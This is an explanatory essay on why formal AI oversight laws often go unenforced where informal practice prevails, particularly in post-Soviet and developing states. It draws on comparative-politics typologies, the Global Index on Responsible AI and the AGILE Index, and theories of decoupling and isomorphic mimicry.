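# How AI oversight rules work where informal practice overrides formal law

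## What does it mean for informal practice to override formal law?

Informal practice overrides formal law when written and unwritten rules conflict and officials follow the unwritten ones. AI oversight is the set of laws, public bodies and procedures through which a state controls how companies and its own offices use artificial intelligence. Many states have adopted such systems in recent years, often based on foreign models. In a good number of these states, mainly post-Soviet, other post-communist and developing ones, officials also follow unwritten rules about whom they may inspect, fine or leave alone.

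Scholars of comparative politics, the study of how different states work in practice, have examined for decades how informal practice overrides formal law. Most of their research concerns elections, courts, civil services and environmental regulation, and very little concerns AI. But its terms can describe what happens when an office that already has its own way of doing things has to apply a new AI law.

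### The parts of an AI oversight regime

An AI oversight regime usually combines seven parts. Each works only if officials or judges behave in a certain way, a condition seldom written into the law.

| Part | What it requires | What it assumes about officials and courts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Systems that could do more harm carry stricter duties | Officials classify their own ministry's system honestly, even where a lower class would save them work |
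| Impact assessment | Before using a system, the user sets out whom it could harm and how | Assessors can report bad news, and someone with power acts on it |
| Audit | An inspector checks the system and its records | The inspector's income and career do not depend on a favourable finding |
| Human review | An official examines the system's output before it takes effect | The official has the time, the knowledge and the freedom to disagree |
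| Labelling | People learn that they are dealing with AI or with AI-made content | Someone checks the labels and penalises their absence |
| Supervisor | A public body receives reports, investigates and fines | Its head can act against a ministry or a well-connected firm and stay in post |
| Redress | People whom a system has harmed can complain and go to court | Judges rule against the state where the law requires it, and the state obeys |

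The European Union's 2024 AI Act contains all seven, and its provisions on human oversight show the assumption most clearly. *Article 14*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The deployer, the body that uses the system, must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's guide to the Act. A software company can supply a stop button, but it cannot supply authority, because whether a junior clerk can safely overrule a system that the minister bought depends on the office where the clerk works.

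Other duties require public bodies to act against their own convenience. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* obliges them to assess how most high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before using them. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that deployers must also inform the supervising authority and suspend the system if its use may endanger health, safety or rights.

None of these high-risk duties has an enforcement record yet, even in the EU, so a state that copies them today is adopting untested rules. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those in education and law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products follow in August 2028.

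The supervisor is rarely a new body. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) recorded 144 bodies with a part in governing general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many different tasks. Only nine were dedicated AI regulators, and four in five existed before they received their AI mandate. The study suggests, as a hypothesis for fieldwork rather than a finding, that these jurisdictions rely on existing bodies' regulatory relationships. If so, an old regulator's unwritten rules carry over to AI oversight along with its staff. The same study found that only four of 31 AI-specific bodies had enforcement powers, one of them under a Kenyan bill that is not yet law. The lack of such powers is a limit in the formal law itself, and it would prevent enforcement even where informal practice did not override the law.

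### Formal rules, informal rules and things that resemble them

Helmke and Levitsky (2003), in *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics*, define a formal institution as a rule, such as a statute or decree, that is openly written down and issued through channels widely accepted as official. An informal institution is a socially shared rule, usually unwritten, that people create, communicate and enforce outside those channels.

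The two political scientists considered simpler definitions and rejected them. One calls rules "formal" if they belong to the state and "informal" if they belong to society. This misses the unwritten rules inside state offices, which matter a great deal for a regulator. Another calls rules "formal" only if an outside party enforces them. This fails because outside parties enforce informal rules too, as mafia bosses do, and as the state itself does in organised corruption.

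The rest of the argument uses an invented example, in which a welfare ministry runs an algorithm that flags some benefit claims as possible fraud. A decree requires an official to review each flagged claim before the ministry stops payment. A year later, most officials are not reviewing any claims.

If officials skip reviews that a decree requires, that alone does not reveal an informal institution. Perhaps nobody checks whether reviews take place, a few officials do them on quiet days, and nobody suffers for doing or skipping them. The decree is then merely weak. Helmke and Levitsky insist on the difference because a written rule can fail without any stable rule replacing it. Their example comes from Guillermo O'Donnell's work on Latin American democracies. Presidents there abused their constitutional powers because little restrained them, but they were not following an informal rule. Clientelism,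 the exchange of favours for political support, did follow rules that everyone involved understood. In *Another Institutionalization*, O'Donnell therefore doubted that new democracies lack institutions. They had elections, and they also had clientelism, which political scientists had failed to recognise as an institution because it was not written down.

A shared habit is different from an informal rule. Officials may all skip the review simply because each of them is poorly paid and overworked. Helmke and Levitsky borrow an example from Daniel Brinks: people take off their coats in a restaurant because they are warm, but they take off their hats in church because a norm requires it. Only the hat involves a rule, because others disapprove of people who keep theirs on. Much petty corruption is a habit, like taking off the coat. It becomes an institution where superiors organise it, or where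 everyone expects it so strongly that officials who refuse are penalised.

Helmke and Levitsky distinguish informal institutions from culture, which is broader, by tying them to shared expectations rather than shared values. Every official in the welfare office may privately believe that claimants deserve a fair hearing and still sign forms unread, because each expects the others to sign and the manager to insist on it. Informal institutions are rules, so they also differ from organisations such as clans and mafias, which are the players. If a clan controls the welfare office, the informal institution is the understanding that its members' claims will be approved.

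In practice, an unwritten rule is at work if an official who opens a case is reprimanded, given a bad posting or shunned by colleagues for doing so. In the published version of their article, Helmke and Levitsky (2004) ask researchers to establish what people expect of one another, which community shares the expectation and how its members punish those who violate it. They conclude that there is probably no substitute for intensive fieldwork. Anyone who judges a country's AI oversight only by reading its laws will therefore miss these rules.

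An informal rule is worth the trouble of finding only if it changes the outcome that the formal rule would produce on its own. Helmke and Levitsky cite Kathleen Collins's study of Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, two post-Soviet states that adopted quite different formal regimes after 1991. Collins argued that by the end of the decade, clan networks had pushed both towards the same kind of government.

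### Four combinations

Informal rules do not always work against formal ones. Helmke and Levitsky sort them along two dimensions. One is whether the formal rule is effective, in the sense that officials routinely enforce it and people comply. The other is whether the informal rule leads to much the same outcome as the formal one would or to a different one. (The 2003 version spoke of compatible and conflicting goals; the resulting types are the same.)

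| | Effective formal rule | Ineffective formal rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes converge** | Complementary | Substitutive |
| **Outcomes diverge** | Accommodating | Competing |

In the first case, the welfare office has an effective decree and a complementary informal rule. The ministry samples the files and disciplines officials who have not done the reviews. The decree does not specify how to review a case, so the staff have worked out their own practice. They telephone the claimant before confirming a flag, and new colleagues show doubtful cases to an experienced one. Anyone who skips the call loses standing in the office. The reviews are better than the decree alone would have made them. Helmke and Levitsky's real example is the United States Senate, whose unwritten norms of courtesy, specialisation and apprenticeship allow it to function.

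In the accommodating case the ministry still enforces the decree, but from the capital it can see only the signatures. Flags arrive faster than anyone can read them. The unwritten rule is to sign everything by Friday, and the head of the office reprimands any official who causes a backlog by reopening files. Officials therefore sign every form without reviewing anything. Accommodating institutions follow the letter of a rule but defeat its spirit, and people resort to them when they dislike what the rule produces but can neither change it nor openly break it. The office is practising façade compliance, meeting the decree's visible requirements in order to avoid its purpose. Such arrangements can last because they relieve the pressure to change the formal rule. In this case the ministry has its signatures, the staff go home on time, and the claimants do not know that a review was due.

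Now suppose the ministry has stopped checking, and payments stop as soon as a claim is flagged. A substitutive rule may still protect some people. By local custom, social workers phone the benefits office about families they know, and clerks wait to hear from them before deciding. A clerk who doesn't wait soon finds that the social workers no longer help with difficult cases. The custom achieves the decree's purpose, which was to have a person look at the claim before the money stops, but without following the decree's procedure. Informal pacts served as a similar substitute in Mexico in the 1990s, when few politicians trusted the electoral courts and government and opposition leaders settled disputed elections between themselves.

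An informal rule competes with a formal one when following either means breaking the other. Here too the decree has no effect, and the office works against its purpose. Everyone understands that the office drops flags against the district governor's relatives and supporters and lets all others stand. An official who honestly reviewed the case of the governor's cousin would obey the decree and lose the job. Helmke and Levitsky cite a study of Ghana's civil service, where most officials believed they would face considerable social consequences if they put bureaucratic rules before their duty to find jobs and favours for family and village.

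The types can overlap. The social workers telephone only about families they know, so their custom helps some claimants but leaves others subject to the algorithm's decision. Helmke and Levitsky accept that one informal institution can belong to more than one type, and that clientelism, the usual example of a competing rule, can stand in for the state in poor districts.

Rich democracies also have informal institutions. The Dutch practice of *gedogen*, under which the authorities knowingly leave parts of the criminal law unenforced, such as those on soft drugs, is a standard example of an accommodating institution. *Understanding Institutional Weakness* (Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo, 2019) describes an American case in which Southern officials after Reconstruction applied literacy tests strictly to Black voters but not to poor white ones. Formal law also depends heavily on unwritten norms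 wherever it works. People pay taxes partly because they expect others to pay, which leaves the state free to pursue those who don't. Formal rules are more often weak in many developing and post-communist states, so research there finds more substitutive and competing institutions. Helmke and Levitsky name Chile, Costa Rica and Singapore among the exceptions.

The type also affects what a reformer can expect. Accommodating rules arise in response to the formal rule, so changing the formal rule's design can remove the reason for them. In the invented office, limiting the number of flags per official might be enough. Kinship obligations and clientelism usually grew up independently of the formal rule, so redrafting it will hardly change them. Stronger enforcement can weaken them over time, as federal enforcement weakened racial segregation in the American South and strong states weakened clan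 politics in postwar Japan and South Korea. Helmke and Levitsky expect this change to be slow.

### How strong is the formal rule?

The typology treats a formal rule as either effective or not. Levitsky and Murillo (2010), in *Variación en la fortaleza institucional*, the Spanish version of a 2009 article, measure a rule's strength on two separate scales, enforcement and stability. Enforcement is high where everyone concerned either routinely complies or runs a high risk of punishment. Stability is a rule's capacity to survive the passage of time and changes in who holds power and what they want.

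The two scales, enforcement and stability, can diverge. In its first post-communist decade, Poland enforced its electoral law but rewrote it so often that parties could not learn from one election how to behave at the next. Mexico's 1917 constitution, by contrast, promised fair elections, secure judges and a weak presidency, and governments kept those promises on the books but ignored them for decades. Levitsky and Murillo think these promises survived partly because nobody enforced them, since honest elections could have threatened the ruling party. An AI law that has gone unchanged for years may likewise have lasted because it threatens nobody. Dormant rules still have some value, because activists often find it easier to get an existing rule enforced than to get a new one passed, as Levitsky and Murillo observe in *Lessons from Latin America*.

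Brinks and colleagues also define a rule's strength, *S*, as the difference between the outcome with the rule and the outcome that would have occurred without it. Suppose the algorithm flags 1,000 claims in a month, 200 of them wrongly. Without the decree, all 200 innocent claimants would lose their benefits; the decree aims to protect them all. If review protects 120 of them, *S* is 120, which is 80 short of the decree's goal. If officials sign all 1,000 forms unread, *S* is zero, even though a count of signatures would show perfect compliance. Brinks and colleagues prefer this absolute figure to the proportion of the goal achieved, because a rule that attempts very little can still achieve a high proportion of its goal.

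Some rules would change nothing even if everyone obeyed them. If the decree had required only a signature, the officials who sign unread forms would be complying fully, and it would still make no difference to claimants. Brinks and colleagues call such a rule insignificant. Their examples include laws in several Latin American countries that require governments to consult indigenous communities before mining and gas projects but give the communities no power to stop them. One study they cite examined 66 consultations in Bolivia, Mexico and Peru, and all of them ended in approval. In Colombia, some communities did win a veto with the Constitutional Court's support. This evidence isn't about AI, but an impact assessment that obliges nobody to change or abandon a system has the same design.

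### Cannot, will not, never meant to

A state might fail to carry out an AI rule it has adopted for three different reasons, which call for different remedies.

The state may be unable to enforce a law. Brinks and colleagues mention too few trained inspectors, missing equipment, and salaries so low that orders from superiors have no effect in practice. Whether a state can enforce a law also depends on how strongly people resist it. During Prohibition, the United States was a strong state that spent heavily on enforcement, but people kept drinking.

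The state may also be able to enforce a rule but choose not to. Alisha Holland found that local politicians in Lima, Santiago and Bogotá often tolerated squatters and street vendors because removing them would have hurt poor people and lost the politicians votes. Holland calls this forbearance, and she estimated that it was worth about $750 million a year to the poor in Lima. Brazil had well-drafted laws against deforestation and the means to apply them, but governments often avoided enforcing them because that would have meant confronting corrupt politicians and criminal networks. A state may also apply a rule to its opponents but not its friends, which is selective enforcement.

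The third possibility is that the rule's makers never intended anyone to carry it out. Levitsky and Murillo call the result a window-dressing institution. Governments adopt one because foreign or domestic audiences consider it proper to have one. This is close to isomorphic mimicry, the copying of outward forms from places where the institutions work. Sometimes the pretence is visible in the drafting. Peru's constitution of 1993 created a Constitutional Tribunal with impressive powers, but the legislature then required six of its seven judges to agree before it could strike down a law. The legislature also chose the judges, and any two of them could protect the government by dissenting.

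Accounts of AI governance often treat these explanations as one. *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (2026), a study of Nigeria that draws on interviews, finds that legal provisions on AI often go unused because agencies may lack the will, the resources or the technical knowledge to apply them. One respondent said, "You cannot regulate what you do not understand." Training would help with that lack of capacity, but not with an agency that understands the system and prefers not to offend its owner.

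The three are hard to tell apart, even for researchers on the spot. A government's capacity depends on its past budgets, so if it says year after year that it lacks money, observers may suspect that it prefers to stay weak. Sincerity can also differ within the same state, as when a parliament means what it enacts but the ministry delays carrying it out. Some laws are aspirational, and legislators pass them knowing that few people will comply at first but hoping to change what people regard as normal. A text with no means of enforcement doesn't prove bad faith either. *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (2025) finds that many AI ethics codes in the Gulf states demand algorithmic transparency but provide no audit procedures. It also describes the codes as possible forerunners of binding law, which accustom firms and lawyers to duties that may come later.

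Observers can learn more by watching what happens once the office can no longer blame a lack of capacity. Suppose a donor pays for twenty trained reviewers in the hypothetical welfare office. If incapacity was the problem, wrongly flagged claimants of every kind should begin to get their money back. If the office was unwilling, the reviewers will probably make progress until they reach a case that matters to the governor. If the decree was a pretence from the start, the reviewers may well be assigned to other work.

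## How can real oversight be told from ceremonial oversight, and how wide is the gap?

Ceremonial oversight has the offices, documents and procedures of control but does not change the behavior of those it oversees. Substantive oversight can stop, change or punish the use of an AI system, even by the powerful. Both come with a law, a supervisor and an annual report, so they are hard to tell apart until a ministry or a well-connected company breaks the rules.

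Such moments are hard to count across countries, so researchers have instead measured the implementation gap, the distance between the rules a state has adopted and the evidence that it carries them out. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for 135 countries and territories in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, which they describe as the largest data collection of its kind.

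### What the Global Index counts

The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation, released the index in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. Canadian and British public money supported it. Researchers for each country searched laws, policies and official records in the national languages, and three further layers of reviewers checked their findings. Together they assessed 376 frameworks and 828 government initiatives, and produced 68,138 data points. The data cover 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025 and do not include Russia. The centre included countries for which it could find a suitable researcher, and governments had no say in the choice.

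In the index, a framework is a national government's law, regulation, policy, strategy or guideline that addresses AI in one of 17 policy areas, such as human oversight, redress or public procurement. EU law also counts because it binds the member states.

Where researchers found a framework, they looked for evidence of implementation. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), the separate methodology for the index, defines this as a programme, project, institution or activity that the national government designed, funded or mandated. One example is enough, whether it is an independent oversight body, an algorithmic audit, a budget line, a training course or an awareness campaign. Researchers counted a gap only where they found a framework but no matching government action.

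The headline percentages therefore describe cases, each being one country in one policy area, rather than whole countries. The 135 countries and 17 areas make 2,295 possible cases. Active frameworks cover 42% of them, or about 960. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55% of those, or about 530. In the remaining 430 or so, a government had adopted rules but the researchers found no evidence that anyone carried them out.

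### How wide is the gap?

The gap is wider in poorer countries. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 66% of cases with active frameworks in the Global North, which they define as developed economies, and in 45% of those in the Global South. The rules are also weaker there, with binding instruments making up 22% of framework cases, compared with 58% in the North.

The North's figure for binding rules depends heavily on the EU AI Act, which accounts for 51 of the 76 cases that the index counts as having gained enforceable rules since its first edition in 2024. Much of the Act had not begun to apply when data collection ended, and the EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. A good part of the North's lead in binding rules therefore consists of duties that no authority has yet enforced.

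The type of action governments took to implement their frameworks matters more than how often they acted. Of the 104 countries with at least one active framework, 70 had run training courses or workshops. Only 28 had an independent oversight body (another chapter gives 29), 23 had standards or certification schemes, and 22 had systems for monitoring and evaluation. Even an independent body may lack enforcement powers, as most AI-specific bodies in the twenty middle-power jurisdictions do.

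Governments were least active in areas where rules would constrain their own use of AI. Only 24 countries (18%) require public bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, the lowest share for any of the 17 areas, and 26% have rules on buying AI for the public sector. Researchers found credible evidence that governments in 35 countries had used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights or democracy. The categories include social scoring, misuse in policing, influence operations and the use of AI in armed conflict. More than half of what they found involved mass biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition in public places.

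AI literacy shows the opposite pattern. A total of 106 countries had a framework or an initiative to teach people about AI. By contrast, 43% of countries had a framework for redress when AI harms people, and 24% had a government initiative. In South and Central America, three of 14 countries had a redress framework and none had an initiative. Vilas Dhar, the head of an American foundation that funds work in this field, writes in a foreword to the index that funders and advocates share the blame, because they too prefer work that is "measurable, fundable, and less contested".

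### The regions and the post-Soviet states

The regional figures show how far the existence of rules, their legal force and government activity can diverge.

| Region (countries) | Policy areas with any framework | With a binding framework | With a government initiative | Average score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern America (2) | 82% | 56% | 74% | 54 |
| Europe (32) | 71% | 46% | 53% | 54 |
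| Middle East (10) | 49% | 3% | 28% | 32 |
| South and Central America (14) | 44% | 15% | 29% | 39 |
| Asia and Oceania (30) | 41% | 8% | 39% | 33 |
| Africa (39) | 21% | 5% | 15% | 22 |
| Caribbean (8) | 13% | 2% | 23% | 22 |

The Middle East has frameworks in about half of all policy areas, more than Asia or Latin America, but almost none are binding. Caribbean governments have initiatives in more policy areas than they have frameworks. The table counts initiatives even where no framework exists, so subtracting the number of initiatives from the number of frameworks does not measure the implementation gap.

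The post-Soviet states outside the EU are spread across most of the ranking. AI policy makes up 60% of the total score, the work of civil society 10%, and "enabling conditions" 30%. These conditions are 15 outside indicators ranging from the rule of law to the price of a mobile phone. A country then loses up to 10% if researchers documented unacceptable uses of AI by its government. The number of categories in the last column is calculated from the published scores and the size of each country's deduction.

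| Country | Rank | Range of ranks under other methods | Total score | AI policy | Enabling conditions | Categories of unacceptable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyzstan | 31 | 28–37 | 51.6 | 54.8 | 58.4 | 1 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26–49 | 42.2 | 33.1 | 62.8 | 2 |
| Moldova | 45 | 41–46 | 42.0 | 35.2 | 60.5 | 0 |
| Georgia | 69 | 67–73 | 32.4 | 20.3 | 65.6 | 0 |
| Kazakhstan | 70 | 69–71 | 32.3 | 23.8 | 55.9 | 0 |
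| Azerbaijan | 76 | 75–77 | 30.0 | 22.1 | 51.1 | 0 |
| Uzbekistan | 83 | 82–88 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 47.0 | 0 |
| Armenia | 95 | 90–96 | 22.5 | 5.7 | 61.8 | 0 |
| Tajikistan | 104 | 103–111 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 38.1 | 0 |
| Belarus | 111 | 102–131 | 15.6 | 2.8 | 45.0 | 3 |
| Turkmenistan | 127 | 124–128 | 11.3 | 1.2 | 34.3 | 0 |

Kyrgyzstan ranks surprisingly high, above South Korea, New Zealand and Singapore, and its score for AI policy is higher than that of the United States. Much of this is due to the Digital Code of 2025, which requires risk assessments for AI systems and allows people to object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court. The version that Adams and colleagues cite is dated 31 July 2025, two months before data collection ended. Hardly anyone could have brought an appeal under it by then, so the score is poor evidence of how Kyrgyz officials behave, though it is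 good evidence of what lawmakers wrote.

Armenia's total has little to do with AI. Enabling conditions contribute 18.5 of its 22.5 points, and the government's AI policy contributes about 3.5. The three Baltic states, also former Soviet republics, rank far higher (Latvia 9th, Estonia 10th and Lithuania 21st), and much of their binding AI law comes from the EU, to which they belong.

### Could a government stage the evidence?

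A government could score fairly well on the index without effective oversight. Each policy area is worth 22 points, and 16 of them depend on the framework: what kind of document it is, how much it covers, whether the drafters consulted outsiders, and whether the text provides for an implementing body and for monitoring. A well-drafted law that nobody applies can therefore earn 16 of 22 points, or 73 on the index's scale of 0 to 100.

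The other six points are for initiatives of any kind, at two points each for up to three. Officials who practise isomorphic mimicry already know how to run workshops, and three of those earn six points, while one inspectorate with the power to ban a system earns two.

The deduction for unacceptable uses is too small to correct this. One documented category lowers a country's score by 4%, and four or more lower it by 10%. China's results imply a total of 48.4 before the deduction and 43.6 after it, which still leaves China in 42nd place. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a government engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well.

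Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not directly assess whether the measures it records are effective, or how AI systems affect people. An independent statistical check found the ranking reliable overall, though some countries in the middle were more sensitive than others to the method. But that kind of check tests whether the ranking would hold if someone weighted the same evidence differently, and it cannot detect staged evidence.

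The opposite error is possible too. Researchers could use only public, verifiable sources, so a missing record may mean that nothing happened or that the state keeps its records secret. The list of 35 governments with unacceptable uses includes Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Uruguay, but not Turkmenistan, Azerbaijan, Tajikistan or Georgia, whose parliament abolished a watchdog over the state's own use of personal data. This is weak evidence that Turkmenistan's security services use AI more carefully than the Dutch government. Misuse is easier to document in the Netherlands, which has a public register of government algorithms, and journalists and courts that can pursue what they find in it. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but argue that the variety of countries on the list shows that such evidence can still be collected.

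Unwritten rules leave no public record either. If an informal practice achieves what a weak law was meant to achieve, as the social workers' calls did in the welfare example, the index shows only that the law was not implemented. The index may also show success when officials appear to apply a law but an unwritten rule stops it from working.

Even an accurate figure of 45% would not show why some frameworks have no evidence of implementation. Robert Opp, the chief digital officer of the United Nations Development Programme, writes in another foreword that low scores reflect shortages of money, infrastructure and expertise, and that "implementation gaps, in many contexts, are development gaps". Dhar argues that so many southern frameworks are non-binding because of weak bargaining power, not lack of capacity, since these governments have to regulate foreign technologies they depend on and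 cannot yet replace. Neither foreword discusses the possibility that a government never meant to carry out its rules. A ministry with no inspectors, one afraid of losing an investor and one that wanted only the appearance of a law would each produce a framework without evidence of implementation.

The index is still useful for cases where it found no evidence of implementation. If researchers who know a country's language and legal system spend months looking for any public trace of implementation and find none, the burden of proof shifts to the government. The 55% of cases with some evidence need more caution, because so much of that evidence consists of training. The share of rules that officials effectively enforce is probably well below 55%, but these data don't show by how much.

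### What the AGILE Index adds

A second index, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* by Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), ranks 40 countries on 43 indicators and includes a section called "governance effectiveness". The researchers work mainly at institutes in Beijing, and Chinese public research programmes funded the project. China came first and the United States second, the reverse of the previous year. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to a more lenient approach to AI legislation, including the repeal of an executive order on AI safety.

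The 17 indicators in the effectiveness section cover how much people know about AI and whether they trust it, whether companies are willing to adopt it, how many AI researchers are women, how many older and poorer people use the internet, how many open models and datasets a country releases, and how much its academics publish on AI governance. None of them records a fine, a refused deployment or a successful complaint.

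This produces odd results. High-income countries average 58 for governance instruments, such as strategies and laws, while other countries average 38. The order reverses for effectiveness, where high-income countries average 43 and the rest 46. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to people in poorer countries accepting AI more readily. Public trust may well come from good oversight, but it may also come from never having heard about the failures. Another part of the index deducts points for reported AI incidents relative to the size of a country's economy, which penalises countries where the press reports them.

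The indicators for governance instruments mostly record whether something exists. All 40 countries have a national AI strategy, so having one no longer distinguishes them. The only question on governance bodies is yes-or-no, so it cannot distinguish a working regulator from a stalled office, such as the AI offices in Rwanda, Ghana and Indonesia.

China ranks first in the AGILE Index and 42nd in the Global Index because the two count different things. The AGILE Index gives credit for AI research, computing power and public optimism. The Global Index gives no credit for these and deducts points for what the state does with AI. Neither ranking shows whether a Chinese regulator could stop a ministry from using an AI system.

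### Better signs of substantive oversight

Better evidence would come from events in which somebody powerful loses something. A workshop costs a government a little money, but a ruling against the interior ministry takes away its control over a system it wanted, so governments have less reason to fake such a ruling. Six signs of this kind are worth looking for, though each can mislead.

| Sign | What to look for | How it can mislead |
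|---|---|---|
| Rulings against state bodies | A regulator or court finds against a ministry or police force, which then obeys | The regulator picks weak agencies and leaves the security services alone |
| Deployments refused or withdrawn | A public body drops or changes a system because an assessor objected | The system was too expensive, or returns later under another name |
| Budget spent | The regulator pays for inspections, testing and investigations | The money goes on conferences and consultants |
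| Staff protected from dismissal | Officials who ruled against the government serve out their terms | The protection exists in law, but nobody has tested it |
| Complaints upheld | People win their cases and receive a remedy | Those with the most to fear never complain |
| Equal treatment of violators | Connected and unconnected offenders face the same penalties for the same breach | The regulator never opens files on the connected ones |

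Adams and colleagues praise Kenya for discontinuing a partnership to build a very large AI and cloud data centre, which would have needed nearly a third of the country's current generating capacity. The decision shows that a government can withdraw from a large technology project, but it is weak evidence about Kenya's AI oversight because the obstacle was electricity.

A low number of refusals is also ambiguous. A regulator that has refused no deployments may be ceremonial, or ministries may fear it so much that they submit only systems they expect it to approve. To tell these apart, an observer needs to know how many systems ministries use, how many they submitted for review and how many they changed before submitting them. Public registers provide some of this information. Canada publishes an inventory of AI uses across federal agencies, and a Colombian directive of September 2025 requires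 public bodies to state the purpose, data and developer of their systems. In most of the world, an observer who learns how many deployments a regulator refused cannot find out how many applications it received.

The signs are more convincing in combination. A legal guarantee of tenure is stronger evidence of real oversight once an official it protects has ruled against a minister and kept the job, and an upheld complaint is stronger evidence if the office that lost has paid.

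### Testing for equal treatment

Among the six signs, equal treatment is the most directly relevant to selective enforcement. It is also the hardest to judge from totals, as a hypothetical example can show.

Suppose 100 companies in a country use high-risk AI systems without the impact assessment that the law requires. Forty belong to ministers' relatives or ruling-party donors. The other 60 have no such connections. The regulator fines 32 companies.

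| | Violators | Fined | Share fined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Unconnected | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 32 | 32% |

An annual report would state that the regulator had fined 32% of violators, which looks respectable for a young agency. But an unconnected company was ten times as likely to pay a fine as a connected one. Chance is a poor explanation for this gap, because a random draw of 32 violators would have included about 13 connected companies.

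A different regulator could reach the same 32% by fining 13 connected companies and 19 others, treating the two groups almost equally, so the overall rate can't be used to tell the two agencies apart. The rate can also rise while the bias grows. If the first regulator hires more inspectors and fines 45 unconnected companies the next year, but still only two connected ones, its overall rate rises to 47% and the ratio grows from ten to fifteen. A donor who had paid for the inspectors would probably see the higher rate as progress.

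The ratio also helps to separate lack of capacity from lack of will. A regulator with too few inspectors might fine hardly anyone, but at the same rate in both groups, such as two of the 40 connected companies and three of the 60 others, which is 5% of each. A lower rate for connected companies doesn't prove lack of will, because they may also have better lawyers and more complicated ownership, which would make them harder for a weak but honest agency to fine. An equal rate doesn't prove good faith either, because an agency set up for show and an agency without money may both fine nobody.

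This test requires four kinds of data. The most important is a list of violators that does not come from the regulator. Suppose the regulator in the example had opened files on only four of the 40 connected companies and fined two of them. Its records would show fines for two of four connected violators and 30 of 60 others, which is 50% in each group. These equal rates would hide the bias, which lay in the decision not to open files on the other 36 connected companies.

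The researcher also needs to define which companies count as connected before looking at the outcomes, or they may assume that any company that escaped a fine had a protector. Ownership registers, party donations, public contracts and family ties can all help identify connections. Thirdly, the breaches have to be comparable, since connected companies might have committed milder ones. Lastly, the researcher must follow each case to its end, because a fine that a court quietly cancels, or that nobody collects, does little to punish the company.

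Few countries could supply all four. Company registers often do not name the real owners, and in a patronal system, where politics runs through personal networks of reward and punishment, the most valuable connections go unrecorded. Local researchers and journalists who try to fill in the missing names may put themselves at risk. Regulators tend to publish the fines they impose but not the cases they drop. If the violator is a public body, researchers may not know that the AI system exists, because 111 of the 135 countries in the Global Index do not require disclosure.

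There are also few AI cases to study. If a regulator has fined none of three connected companies and two of four others, seven cases are too few to tell whether it is biased. Older fields such as tax, pollution control and labour inspection have thousands of recorded violations and decades of files. For now, a researcher who wants to know how a country's officials treat connected offenders will usually have to start with those records, then find out whether the same officials or their colleagues will soon supervise AI.

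## Why do governments adopt AI rules they do not carry out?

A government gets much of the benefit of an AI law or strategy on the day it publishes the document. The burdens come later, when it has to pay inspectors and overrule its own ministries. Sociologists described the same pattern in schools, hospitals and companies half a century ago, and development researchers have since applied their explanation to states.

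### Rules adopted for legitimacy

John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out that explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that people in a modern society share beliefs about what a proper organisation has, such as a planning unit or a safety committee. An organisation with these structures looks competent and finds it easier to get money, staff and protection from criticism, whether or not the structures help with the work. Often they don't, because they were copied from elsewhere or contradict each other. The organisation then keeps the structures but lets the daily work go on separately, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It avoids close inspection to keep the two apart, and managers and outsiders trust that everyone is doing their job.

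Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. A head teacher can believe in the school's official teaching plan and never enter a classroom to see whether anyone follows it. Similarly, a minister can be proud of an AI strategy and never check whether anyone carries it out.

States are now expected to have an AI strategy. About 126 of 135 governments have made some commitment on responsible AI, according to Vilas Dhar's foreword to the Global Index. If governments adopt strategies to gain legitimacy, states with very different means should produce similar documents, and in South Asia they have. India, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, Nepal and Bhutan all published AI strategies between 2018 and 2025, some only in draft. *AI Governance In South Asia*, by the Indian research centre CeRAI, finds similar approaches in all five despite their unequal infrastructure and institutions. But their approaches would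 also be similar if the five governments had sincerely learned from the same good examples.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell refined the idea in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) by separating policy–practice decoupling, where people do not follow a rule, from means–ends decoupling, where people follow it but it does little to achieve its purpose. In the invented welfare office, officials who never open a flagged file are an example of policy–practice decoupling. If they carefully check every file, but their checklist covers only whether the paperwork is complete, the result is means–ends decoupling, because they follow the rule and the wrong flags stay in place.

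Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling, in which organizations carry out policies that do little to achieve their goals, to spread as outside monitoring grew stricter, because an office that has to prove it holds reviews will hold them. A donor who counts completed AI impact assessments may therefore lead a ministry that did none to start producing useless ones.

### Why the trap is stable

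In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) applied this reasoning to governments in poor countries. They argue that isomorphic mimicry, the copying of outward forms, hides an organisation's failure to do its work. Their evidence comes from schools, courts and public finance, and none of it concerns AI.

In the Solomon Islands, a foreign mission helped restore order after violence in the early 2000s and built a modern jail and courthouse for millions of dollars. The courts used the new building twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. Mozambique rebuilt its public finances on international models, and only two African countries, South Africa and Mauritius, did better on a donor-designed assessment. Mozambique's grades averaged B for laws and procedures but C for practice. Officials complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they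 needed.

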